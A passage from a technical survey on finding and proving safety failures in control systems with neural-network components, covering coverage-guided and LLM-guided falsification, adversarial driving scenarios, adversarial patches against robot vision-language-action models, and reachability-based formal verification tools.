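*FalsifAI* builds a falsification method on eight coverage criteria of this kind. An outer search looks for inputs that make the neurons behave in new ways, and an inner search changes the promising ones locally to lower the robustness. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's method has a similar division, in which a global search supplies starting points for gradient descent. *FalsifAI* uses coverage to choose the starting points but still uses robustness to determine whether an input causes a failure.

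It is uncertain how well neuron coverage predicts failures. In preliminary experiments on adaptive cruise control, adding coverage to falsification raised the falsification rate. This doesn't show that the information about neurons caused the improvement, because a search with more varied starting points may do better however it chooses them. To isolate the effect, a tester has to compare the coverage-guided search with one that varies the inputs just as widely but uses no information from inside the network.

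*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage. It describes the link between higher coverage and more errors found as an underlying assumption of the field, and lists the correlation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. There is particular reason to doubt the assumption in a control loop, because a hard but harmless braking maneuver may activate many new neurons, while a car that drifts out of its lane through small steering errors may activate only the usual ones. Coverage is therefore more plausible as a way to escape a local minimum than as a measure of the system's safety.

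### An engineer's hints

An engineer who knows the system often has a good idea of what would make it fail. ATheNA lets the engineer write this idea down as a score and minimizes a weighted average:

w · robustness score + (1 − w) · hand-written score

The team that reverse-engineered the competition's models for this purpose set w for each requirement according to how much they trusted the two parts.

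A well-chosen hand-written score can save many simulations. In one benchmark, a pacemaker must deliver between 8 and 15 pulses in 10 seconds. The tester controls the lower limit on the heart rate, which can range from 50 to 90 beats per minute. At 50 beats per minute, only about eight beats fit into 10 seconds, so a low limit is the obvious thing to try. ATheNA's hand-written score steers the search toward low limits. With a free choice of signal, ATheNA found a violation in all ten trials, after an average of 129.7 simulations. Random sampling did so in eight trials, after an average of 571.8.

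The gear requirements show how a hint can mislead. For first and fourth gear, ATheNA ignored the robustness and used only the hand-written score. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in parentheses:

| Requirement and input format | Random sampling | ATheNA |
|---|---|---|
| First gear (AT51), free | 1 (923.0) | 5 (390.2) |
| First gear (AT51), prescribed | 10 (20.5) | 10 (85.9) |
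| Fourth gear (AT54), free | 3 (932.0) | 0 |
| Fourth gear (AT54), prescribed | 10 (47.9) | 10 (119.0) |

The hint helped in one case and was worse than random sampling in the other three. ATheNA used the same scores for both input formats, so a throttle pattern suited to smooth signals may have been a poor guide for signals with sudden jumps.

On AT1, ATheNA's hand-written score rewards high throttle during the first 17 seconds, but the requirement covers 20 seconds. The near miss that reached 119.6 had full throttle until almost second 17 and then eased off, so it gets nearly the best possible score without violating the requirement. This gap can't fully explain ATheNA's failure on AT1. In the prescribed format, one segment covers seconds 15 to 20, so rewarding high throttle up to second 17 is enough, yet ATheNA still failed in all ten trials. Even when the score rewards the right behavior,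 ATheNA's simulated annealing has to bring several values close to their limits at once.

The bigger drawback is labor, because someone has to study the model and write a new score for every requirement. Developers who write hints also tend to look for failures they already expect.

### What a language model can get from signal names

Some of an engineer's knowledge is ordinary knowledge about the world. Anyone who drives knows that full throttle and no brake make a car go fast, but an optimizer that sees ten numbered inputs has to discover this. LLM-Falsifier, the tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, gives a language model the names of the signals and asks it to propose the input:

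1. Extract the names and ranges of the inputs from the Simulink file and put them in a prompt with the STL formula.
2. Ask the language model for one input, as a list of numbers.
3. Simulate it and compute the robustness and the critical time.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop. Otherwise, add the input, its robustness, samples of the output signals and their values at the critical time to the prompt.
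5. Return to step 2, keeping only the ten most recent attempts in the prompt.

The evaluation of LLM-Falsifier covered 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, with a free choice of signal, and ranked tools by falsification rate, then by mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in all ten runs.

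LLM-Falsifier won narrowly on nine of the 14 requirements, saving fewer than five simulations compared with the best competition tool, which was FReaK in all nine cases. It made a large difference on two requirements. One concerns the magnet's first 3 seconds. The other requires all five cars in a line to keep their distance, and LLM-Falsifier needed 9.0 simulations for it, while FReaK needed 110.5.

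Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran a smaller language model, gpt-5-nano, with four versions of the prompt to find out which information helped. The table shows the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations for three requirements. AT6b says that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. CC5 is a nested requirement on the distances between the five cars.

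| Information in the prompt | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered inputs, ranges and robustness | 9 (25.2) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (12.0) |
| Also signal names and the formula | 10 (1.4) | 9 (50.7) | 5 (59.0) |
| Also output values | 10 (1.4) | 10 (14.2) | 4 (49.5) |
| Also the critical time | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.3) | 7 (29.0) |

On AT1, adding the names and the formula together reduced the average from 25.2 simulations to 1.4, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The team also tried an open language model, and its output included the expected reason: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

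The result without names is also notable, because uniform random sampling found no violation of AT1 in 15,000 draws. Language models may tend to try extreme values. If a tester sets each of the ten values at random to one of its two limits, only the first four throttle values and the first two brake values have to be right to violate AT1, which happens once in 64 tries on average. Random choice between the limits would therefore be a better baseline for AT1 than uniform sampling. The names still help, because the language model can use them to decide which limits to choose.

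On AT6b, the output values helped most. A violation requires both a low engine speed and a high vehicle speed, but the scale problem causes the robustness value to mask one of the two margins. A language model given both signals can identify which one to change.

On CC5, the small model did worse when given more information, possibly because it parsed the nested formula incorrectly and then followed the wrong plan. The larger gpt-5-mini, with more time to reason, succeeded in all ten runs with an average of 17.1 simulations. Uniform random sampling also succeeds every time on CC5, but takes 28.5 simulations on average.

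The competition's models and requirements are public, so a language model may have seen them, or even their counterexamples, during training. A test on an unpublished system would show how much of the advantage comes from understanding the names. The magnet results suggest that this understanding has limits. The magnet's only input is a commanded position, which gives few clues about how to keep the magnet from settling, and LLM-Falsifier rarely found a violation of the standard requirement.

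A method that needs fewer simulations isn't always faster. With gpt-5-mini, one iteration on the car took 81.8 seconds on average, so the 4.7 iterations for AT6b took over six minutes. Random sampling needs 251.3 simulations but would finish sooner if each took less than about 1.5 seconds. If a simulation takes an hour, the language model's running time hardly matters.

### Gears again, and feedback during the run

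With gpt-5-mini, the language model used in the main comparison, LLM-Falsifier found violations of the second- and third-gear requirements in every run but never of the first- and fourth-gear requirements. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, it found a violation of the fourth-gear requirement in one run out of ten. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures to flat robustness values, which stay at fixed levels such as 0.5, and suggest telling the language model how engine speed determines the gear. The form of the signal probably also matters, as it did for random sampling, because LLM-Falsifier interpolates smoothly between its control points.

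Two tools that entered the competition in 2026 help to separate the causes. GLLMPro also asks a language model, GPT-5, for inputs, but requests up to eight at a time and filters out duplicates and invalid ones before simulating. Its prompt contains the requirement, a description of the inputs and outputs, and past robustness values. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Both used the prescribed format of constant segments. The figures for LLM-Falsifier are those with gpt-5-mini:

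| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier, free | Random, prescribed | GLLMPro, prescribed | CRLFal, prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 (1.0) | 0 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (30.7) |
| AT51, first gear | 0 | 10 (20.5) | 10 (36.4) | 10 (40.7) |
| AT54, fourth gear | 0 | 10 (47.9) | 10 (161.0) | 10 (23.3) |
| AT6b | 10 (4.7) | 10 (472.2) | 9 (316.7) | 10 (53.3) |

With constant segments, GLLMPro found violations of both gear requirements in every trial, but random sampling needed fewer simulations. The signal format therefore caused much of the difficulty, and the language model's knowledge of cars gave no visible advantage on gears. GLLMPro also needed far more simulations than LLM-Falsifier on AT6b. The missing output values could explain this, since output values made the biggest difference on AT6b in the prompt experiment, but the two tools also use different language models and input formats.

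Unlike the other methods, CRLFal chooses the input during the run. Its network observes the system's current output and sets the next piece of the input. After each piece, a monitor estimates how much the latest behavior contributed to a violation and turns this into a reward, so the search gets feedback many times per run instead of one robustness value at the end. On CC4, another nested requirement on the five cars, CRLFal found a violation in eight of ten trials with a budget of 100 simulations, while random sampling found none with 1,500. Its developers reported no results for the magnet or the condenser, so it is unknown whether feedback during the run helps as much when the controller is a neural network.

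## What if the learned component reads images or makes discrete choices?

The networks in the condenser and magnet benchmarks take a few numbers and return a command that varies smoothly with them, whereas a camera-based braking system may take nearly two million pixel values and return only "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The costate method multiplies derivatives backward along the run, so if a component's derivative is zero or missing, the gradient omits every effect that passes through that component.

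### Where the gradient is lost

A classifier computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the brakes engage when the score for "vehicle ahead" exceeds 0.5. If a darker scene lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8, the brakes still engage and the rest of the run stays the same. The derivative of the decision is therefore zero, so the gradient does not reflect that an even darker scene might change the decision.

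One fix is to soften the decision by making the braking force follow the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−k (score − 0.5))) instead of a step. With k = 20, the slope at a score of 0.9 is only 0.007, which gives the search almost no guidance. With k = 5, the slope is 0.52, but the softened system applies only 88% of the braking force at that score, while the real system applies all of it. As with a surrogate model, the tester has to check every counterexample on the original system.

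Yaghoubi and Fainekos propose another fix as future work. The tester would change the system's inputs to move the network's inputs toward the decision boundary, beyond which the network gives the answer that leads to a violation. In the braking example, the search would first push the score down toward 0.5 and then look at the distance to the other vehicle. The search can usually follow the slope of the score even where the decision has no slope. But the tester has to know in advance which wrong answer would cause a violation, and when. Yaghoubi and Fainekos give no algorithm for this and didn't test it.

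ReLU kinks are milder because the network's output stays continuous there and only the matrix A jumps. But a ReLU node that outputs zero passes no gradient until some other change in the run activates it.

A mode switch in the plant requires a correction to the linearized prediction. Suppose a state x rises at a rate of 1 until it reaches 1, and at a rate of 3 afterwards. Starting from 0, it switches at t = 1 and reaches 4 at t = 2. Starting from 0.1, it switches at t = 0.9 and reaches 4.3 at t = 2. The difference grows from 0.1 to 0.3, but A is zero in both modes, so the linearizations predict that it stays at 0.1. The missing factor of 3 is the ratio of the two rates, which the formula in *Local Descent* supplies. No formula helps if a small change makes the run miss the switch altogether, because the outcome then jumps.

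When the learned component reads camera images, the simulation needs a renderer, the software that draws the scene. In a standard renderer, each pixel shows whichever surface is in front, so if a car moves slightly sideways, the pixels at its edge switch abruptly from road to car. *ALLUDE* (2026) points out that Unreal Engine, a photorealistic game engine, isn't differentiable, and neither are the simulation benchmarks built on it. Testers have either searched without a gradient or found a way to compute one that bypasses the renderer.

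### Bounding the classifier from both sides

Dreossi and colleagues search without a gradient. The input to their emergency-braking system consists of a starting speed from 0 to 40 mph, a starting distance from 0 to 60 m, and any color picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. No search can cover all those pictures, so they first find out for which speeds and distances the pictures matter:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and simulate many speeds and distances. Any collision that remains is a counterexample that has nothing to do with the classifier.
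2. Replace it with one that is always wrong. Set aside the speeds and distances that are safe even then.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second. This is the region of uncertainty, where the real classifier's answer decides the outcome.
4. Look for pictures from this region that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the full loop with those pictures, speeds and distances.

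For step 4, they describe a picture by three numbers between 0 and 1: the sideways position of the vehicle ahead, its distance, and the brightness. They then test the classifier at 1,000 points in the cube of possible values, spaced more evenly than random draws. One such spacing method is the Halton sequence, which in base 2 begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, with each new point falling into a gap between earlier ones.

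Interpolating between the tested points gives a rough map of where the classifier fails. On 300 new pictures, the map's predictions differed from the output of the image classifier AlexNet 8.7% of the time, and from that of Inception-v3, another image classifier, 17.3% of the time. AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road, outside either lane.

In step 5, the robustness is the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead, in meters, so a value of −24.60 means that the simulated car continued 24.6 m past the point of impact.

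| Starting speed and distance | AlexNet misses the vehicle | AlexNet recognizes the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | −24.60 | not reported |
| 27 mph, 45 m | −23.86 | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | −24.38 | 12.41 |
| 24 mph, 35 m | 7.40 | not reported |
| 25 mph, 45 m | 7.67 | not reported |
| 28 mph, 50 m | 9.93 | not reported |

In the second and third rows, Dreossi and colleagues moved the lead vehicle from the middle of the road to one side, where AlexNet recognizes it. The collision no longer occurred at the same speed and distance, which is good evidence that the misclassification had caused the collision. In the last three rows, the misclassification was harmless.

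The two extreme classifiers bound the real one only if always being wrong is the worst case. This is plausible for emergency brakes, since a missed vehicle can only delay braking. A car that also swerves around obstacles might do worse with a classifier that keeps switching between right and wrong answers. Step 2 could then exclude from the search a combination that is safe with both extremes but fails with the real classifier.

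Dreossi and colleagues also call their setting gray-box, meaning that the tester can query the classifier outside the loop. Their method doesn't need the classifier's derivatives, so it works with any kind of network. In a second case study, a car in a driving simulator has to brake for cows. The car's ReLU network had classified 95% of its validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues skipped the bounding steps and varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. They found a cluster of misclassified pictures and an isolated one. In most of the simulations they ran with such pictures, the car hit the cow.

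### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

In the braking example, the user had to define by hand which picture corresponds to each distance in the simulation. A simulator that draws the camera image removes this step, because the tester can change the scene directly. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, tested a simulated car this way. A network called SqueezeDet finds cars and pedestrians in the camera image, and a simple controller brakes, or brakes and steers away, when it predicts a collision. The car drives down a one-way street between parked cars while a pedestrian steps out from between two of them, crosses most of the road, and turns back.

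The tester chooses 16 parameters. Thirteen are discrete: the colors and models of five vehicles, the colors of the pedestrian's shirt and pants, and whether there is fog. The other three are continuous: the starting positions of the tested car and one other vehicle, and the pedestrian's walking speed. With four values for each continuous parameter, there are 31.25 billion combinations.

A covering array is a short list of tests that contains every combination of values for any two parameters. Here 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs of values. They can miss failures that depend on three parameters. Three parameters with five values each have 125 combinations, and 47 tests can include at most 47 of them.

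Collisions were easy to find with such a simple controller, so Tuncali and colleagues looked for borderline cases instead, in which the car barely hits something or barely misses it. These are more useful to a designer than crashes no car could have avoided. The search therefore minimizes the absolute value of the robustness. They compared three strategies in 20 trials of 200 simulations each:

- random sampling of all 16 parameters
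- the 47 covering-array tests, then random sampling of the three continuous parameters, starting from the most promising tests
- the same 47 tests, then simulated annealing over the continuous parameters

On average, the third strategy came closest to the boundary and pure random sampling stayed farthest from it. In one covering-array test, SqueezeDet failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. Simulated annealing, which kept the colors and models and changed only the positions and the walking speed, found a run in which the same kind of detection failure led to a rear-end collision.

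*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) continues this work with 195 covering-array tests and up to 300 further simulations for each requirement. It uses simulated annealing because the gradient of the objective function can't be computed.

### Training an adversary

In all of these tests, the tester fixes the scene before the run starts. An adversary that reacts to the car under test can wait for the right moment to act. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden used reinforcement learning to train a network that drives the lead car on a highway. The car behind it has a neural-network controller that should keep a two-second gap.

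In this black-box test, the adversary receives the follower's speed and acceleration, the relative speed and the gap every 40 milliseconds, and sets the lead car's acceleration. Its reward is 1 divided by the gap in seconds, capped at 100, so a 2-second gap earns 0.5 and a 0.1-second gap earns 10. Kuutti and colleagues limited the lead car's speed and acceleration to plausible values so that a collision reveals a fault in the follower.

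They tested two followers, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, in 50,000 episodes each. Episodes lasted five minutes or until a collision.

| | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the adversary | 11,227 | 16 |
| Collisions in an earlier 10-hour test | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap in the 10-hour test | 1.74 s | 1.11 s |

In the 10-hour test, the lead car followed hand-written maneuvers with random parameters. The imitation-trained follower looked safer there because its gap to the lead car never fell below 1.74 seconds. Adversarial testing exposed its flaw. The follower keeps accelerating whenever the gap exceeds two seconds, even if the lead car is already braking. To exploit this, the lead car pulls away, waits until the follower is accelerating hard, and then brakes as hard as it can.

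The difference in testing time makes the comparison with the manual test less impressive. Depending on the speed range, the adversary needed an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, or about 20 to 86 hours of driving, before its first collision with the imitation-trained follower. A 10-hour test would probably have missed the flaw even with the adversary driving. Running the random maneuvers for thousands of hours would have shown how much the training helped, but Kuutti and colleagues didn't do this.

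The gap between the two followers is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that imitation is the cause, because the follower trained by reinforcement learning also has memory and receives its own acceleration as an input. All 16 of that follower's collisions occurred when the lead car was allowed to reach 35 m/s, above the 30 m/s limit in the follower's training. A single adversary doesn't find every flaw, because each training run tended to converge on one way of causing collisions.

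### Driving planners that read camera images

Many newer driving systems use a single end-to-end planner that takes camera images and returns a path. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) ran two such planners on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with photorealistic collision scenarios. SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of the runs and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%, although nobody had tailored the scenarios to either planner.

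The DiffusionDrive planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so a search for misclassified images would have missed most of these failures. However, the criterion for detection is loose, because a vehicle counts as detected if the planner recognizes it in at least half of the cases at distances between 5 and 35 m.

Seyam and colleagues wanted to find scenes in which a particular planner fails, which required the gradient of a collision cost with respect to another vehicle's motion. Rendering one 5.4-second scene for six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, and one attack needs around 60 renders, so each attack takes about 84 GPU-hours, not counting the time to differentiate the renderer.

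They removed the images from the search instead. They copied the part of the planner that chooses the path, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small network to supply the internal features that this part normally gets from the cameras. The small network takes a bird's-eye description of the scene as input and has 0.83 million parameters, compared with about 90 million in each full planner. DiffusionDrive picks the best of several candidate paths, a discrete choice that would block the gradient, so they replaced that choice with a smooth approximation.

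Gradient descent then adjusts the other vehicle's acceleration and steering at every time step, while the copied planner updates its path in response. Seyam and colleagues rejected an attack if they found no escape path that started after a one-second reaction time and kept 4 m away from the attacker. This ruled out 15% of attacks. Generating 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner. They estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would take about 4,300 GPU-hours.

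The search requires white-box access to the planner's weights. It also assumes the cameras report the scene correctly, so it can't find failures that start with a missed detection. The weaknesses it finds seem specific to the planner, because retraining on the scenes helped each planner most when the search had targeted that planner.

Other closed-loop tests don't need the planner's weights. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a black-box planner drives the tested car while a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, steers one hostile vehicle. The other cars follow a standard car-following rule, and dangerous situations arise from how the vehicles interact rather than from a script. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) records one episode and uses the data to select a dangerous but physically plausible path for a nearby vehicle. It then runs a second episode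 in which the vehicle follows that path and a generative model turns the traffic into camera images for the tested planner.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". In tests of these models, the adversary usually changes how something looks by adding a printed patch to the scene or a pattern to an object's surface. The search then needs a differentiable renderer to compute the derivative of the image with respect to the colors of the patch or pattern.

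Gaussian splatting is one such renderer. It represents a scene as colored 3D blobs and blends them into an image, so that gradients can flow from the image back to every blob (*Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). When a blob moves a little, the pixel colors change gradually. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects differentiable rendering to a photorealistic simulator, so that a tester can optimize an object's appearance under the simulator's conditions.

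*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes only the rendering of the attacked object differentiable. The simulator MuJoCo calculates the physics and draws the scene. A second, differentiable renderer draws the object with the same position, camera angle and lighting, and the software pastes it into MuJoCo's image. The gradient runs from the robot's command back through the model and the pasted object to the object's surface colors. The resulting patterns made the robot fail in up to 96.7% of its attempts.

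This gradient covers less of the loop than the costate does. It measures how far each command departs from the one the model gives for the unaltered object, but not how a wrong command moves the arm and changes the next image. To partly make up for this, Chen and colleagues give more weight to moments when the image changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) uses the same combination of renderers but repeats short simulations with the current pattern, so that the search works with camera views the robot actually reaches. These approximations may be good enough to disrupt a task, but they are less suited to a violation that requires many small errors to add up in one direction.

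*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compares levels of access on OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. A failure here means the robot doesn't complete its task.

| What the robot's camera sees | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered scene | 23.5% |
| Harmless patch | 39.5% |
| Physical patch, black-box search | 79.3% |
| Simulated patch, black-box search | 86.0% |
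| Either kind of patch, white-box search | 100% |

Full access still helps, but most of the damage is possible without it. The quality of the search also matters. An earlier black-box attack, TMA-NES, reached only 42.3% with simulated patches and 39.3% with physical ones, about the same as a harmless patch.

The harmless patch is an important control because OpenVLA often fails when something unusual enters its view. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a similar failure rate of 34.8% for patches of random noise. But optimized patches do far more harm. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested seven attacks on OpenVLA in four groups of tasks, with 100 attempts per group. Without a defense, the robot failed every attempt in 20 of the 28 combinations of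 attack and task group, and its highest success rate in any combination was 10%.

These failure rates aren't comparable with the falsification rates in the competition, because an arm that stops moving counts as a failure just like an arm that hits someone, whereas an STL requirement can separate the two. The attacks are also more persistent than many real disturbances. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) notes that most evaluations leave the patch in view for the whole attempt. An earlier test removed the attack halfway through but didn't compare it with harmless disturbances of the same length, so it couldn't show whether the robot failed to recover because of the optimized pattern or because the disturbance had lasted so long. *Beyond Patch Removal* adds control runs that match the attack in how much of the view it covers, how large the robot's errors are, and how long those errors keep pointing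 in the same direction.

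## How does formal verification analyze the same loop?

A falsifier examines one run at a time, whereas formal verification computes sets of states that cover every permitted run. The usual method, reachability analysis, starts from the set of permitted initial states and computes which states the closed loop can reach during each short time interval. If none of these states violates the requirement, no permitted run does.

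Formal verification requires white-box access. The matrices A and B that guide the gray-box search aren't enough, because they describe the loop only near a single run.

### One control period at a time

A digital controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading. This interval is the control period. Reachability analysis treats each period in four steps:

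1. Take the set of possible states at the start of the period, and bound the network's output over that whole set.
2. Solve the plant's equations for the whole set, allowing any command within those bounds and any permitted external input.
3. Compare all the states reached during the period, not only those at its end, with the requirement.
4. Use the set of states at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

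The exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. In step 3, a tool can check directly whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) also describes an alternative, in which the tool adds the requirement to the end of the model as extra layers and uses a solver to check whether any permitted state can violate it.

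The calculation can also run backward. According to *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), forward analysis finds where the system could end up from a given starting set, and backward analysis finds the states from which it could end up in a given final set. Yang and Ozay's search also works backward from the unsafe states, but its sets contain only states from which a violation is possible, while a proof needs sets that contain all such states.

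### Why the computed set grows too large

The one-state loop from the gradient calculation shows how the error builds up. The plant is dx/dt = x + u + w, where w may take any value between −1 and 1. The network outputs u = −2x, and the loop starts at x(0) = 0. Suppose first that the controller updates its command every 0.1 seconds. The first command is 0, and x ends the first period between −0.105 and 0.105, so the second command lies between −0.210 and 0.210.

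A tool that stores only this interval has to allow for every combination of state and command, including x = 0.105 with u = +0.210, even though the network's command at x = 0.105 is −0.210. After the second period, the tool's upper bound is 0.244, while the true maximum is 0.199. The excess grows because a larger set of states leads to a wider interval of commands, which leads to an even larger set of states. After ten periods, the bound is 4.84 and the true maximum is 0.671.

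The gap is even wider if the network updates its command continuously, as in the original example. Let r be the largest possible distance of x from zero. With an independent interval for the command, the worst case is a command that pushes x outward with strength 2r:

dr/dt = r + 2r + 1, so r(1) = (e³ − 1)/3 ≈ 6.36

In the real loop, the command pushes x back toward zero:

dr/dt = r − 2r + 1, so r(1) = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632

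The requirement that x stay below 0.7 for one second therefore holds, but a tool can prove it only if it tracks how the command depends on the state. The controller stabilizes the plant through this dependence, which the interval calculation discards.

With several state variables, the shape of the set can cause a similar error. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square set of states by 45 degrees, and the tool encloses the result in an upright box, whose sides are √2 times as long as the square's. After eight such steps, the real set is back where it started, but the sides of the computed box are 16 times as long. This is called the wrapping effect. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) names this effect and the use of boxes as main reasons for the large errors of early tools.

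### Keeping track of the dependence

A *zonotope* describes a set as a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that can take any value from −1 to 1. At the start of the second period in the example, x = 0.105a and u = −0.210a, with the same coefficient a in both. Over 0.1 seconds, the plant multiplies x by 1.105 and adds 0.105 times the command and the external input. With b for the external input, the new state is

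0.116a − 0.022a + 0.105b = 0.094a + 0.105b

The largest value is 0.199, which is the true maximum. The two terms in *a* partly cancel, which can't happen if the tool replaces them with separate intervals. Zonotopes also avoid the wrapping effect under rotation, because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the coefficients, so they can describe curved sets.

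Real networks aren't linear, so a tool has to approximate their activation functions. *Linear bound propagation*, of which CROWN is the best-known version, encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input. It builds these functions from pairs of lines that bound each node's output. For example, if a ReLU node's input z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, its output lies between the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.05.

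The example controller can be written with two ReLU nodes as u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x), which is the same as −2x. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, these lines give

−2x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −2x + 0.1

The bounds keep the slope of −2 but add a margin of 0.1 on each side. For states between −r and r, the margin is r, which changes the growth equation to dr/dt = r − 2r + r + 1 = 1. The bound after one second is then 1.0, which is far better than 6.36 but not enough to prove the limit of 0.7. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds.

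*Splitting* the set removes the margin in this example. If x is between 0 and 0.1, the first node outputs x and the second outputs 0, so u = −2x exactly. Between −0.1 and 0, the nodes swap roles and u is again exactly −2x. If the tool splits the set at zero in every period, it gets back to 0.632. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combined splitting with linear programs and obtained bounds ten times tighter than those of an earlier method, in half the computing time.

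But each added dimension multiplies the number of pieces. Splitting each of six state variables into four parts gives 4,096 boxes. The most common approach, splitting only the starting set, also doesn't reduce the uncertainty in an external input, because the input can still vary throughout the run in every piece. The one-state loop starts from a single point, so it has no starting set to split.

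*Taylor models* mainly handle the plant, whose equations may be nonlinear. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For dx/dt = −x, the state after 0.1 seconds is

x(0.1) = (1 − 0.1 + 0.005) x(0) + error

If x(0) lies between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.00017. The starting state is still a variable in the result, so the dependence on it isn't lost. Some tools approximate the network by a polynomial too. According to Manganaris and colleagues, Sherlock and later versions of Verisig used Taylor models for this, while ReachNN used Bernstein polynomials, which work with more types of activation functions.

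### Proved safe, proved unsafe, or undecided

An over-approximation contains every state the loop can reach and usually some that it can't. If the set contains no unsafe states, the tool has proved the safety requirement. If the requirement is to reach a goal, the whole set has to lie inside the goal region at a time the requirement allows.

An overlap with the unsafe states doesn't prove a violation, because it may contain only states that the loop never reaches. To prove a violation, a tool simulates one run from a single starting state and input, then computes a set around that run to account for the simulation's numerical error. If the whole set lies beyond the limit at some moment, the violation is certain. In the one-state loop, the constant input w = 1 brings x to 0.632, so a tool can prove that x exceeds a limit of 0.5. The same check could show whether the tiny violation in Yaghoubi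 and Fainekos's feedforward example was real.

In all other cases the result is undecided. The interval calculation leaves the limit of 0.7 undecided, since its bound of 6.36 is above the limit but no run violates the limit. An undecided result doesn't mean a failure is more likely. The user can try again with smaller pieces, shorter steps or higher-order polynomials, until memory or time runs out.

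### Proofs without a reachable set

A barrier function proves safety without following the runs over time. The user looks for a boundary that no run can cross outward. In the one-state loop with continuous updates, x = 1 is such a boundary, because dx/dt there is −1 + w, which is never positive. So x never exceeds 1, however long the run lasts, whereas a reachable set covers only the period the tool computes it for.

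Barrier functions are less precise about time. A fixed boundary at 0.7 fails even though the system meets the requirement for the first second, because with w = 1 the state crosses 0.7 after about 1.2 seconds. For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the barrier function. Manganaris and colleagues point out that training only checks the barrier condition at sampled points, so a solver has to confirm it everywhere else.

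Hamilton-Jacobi analysis treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game and computes the states from which the controller can always avoid the unsafe set. The traditional version divides the state space into a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with four state variables needs 10⁸ points, and one with twelve, such as a quadrotor, needs 10²⁴. Newer versions use a neural network instead of a grid, so their solution is only approximate.

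### Four current tools

The falsification benchmarks for the car, the magnet and the condenser belong to one category of the ARCH competition. A separate category is for proofs about neural-network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe its four participants:

| Tool | How it bounds the network | How it handles the plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, layer by layer | Set-based methods for linear and nonlinear equations |
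| CROWN-Reach | CROWN and α-CROWN | Taylor models |
| immrax | CROWN | Intervals, or polytopes around a central run |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |

CORA can automatically refine its approximation of individual nodes when the bounds are too loose. CROWN-Reach inserts the linear bounds from the network into the Taylor models of the plant, so it keeps track of how the command depends on the state from one period to the next. It computes the network bounds on GPUs, so it can handle very large networks, but it computes the Taylor models on CPUs.

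JuliaReach requires more manual setup, because users choose the order of the polynomials, an error tolerance and the splits for each benchmark. In the TORA benchmark, a rotating weight must steady a cart on a spring. For its ReLU controller, JuliaReach had to split the starting set into 240 boxes, while CROWN-Reach needed 12. The CORA team also tuned its settings for every benchmark, so the competition shows what developers can achieve with their own tools, and a first-time user may do worse.

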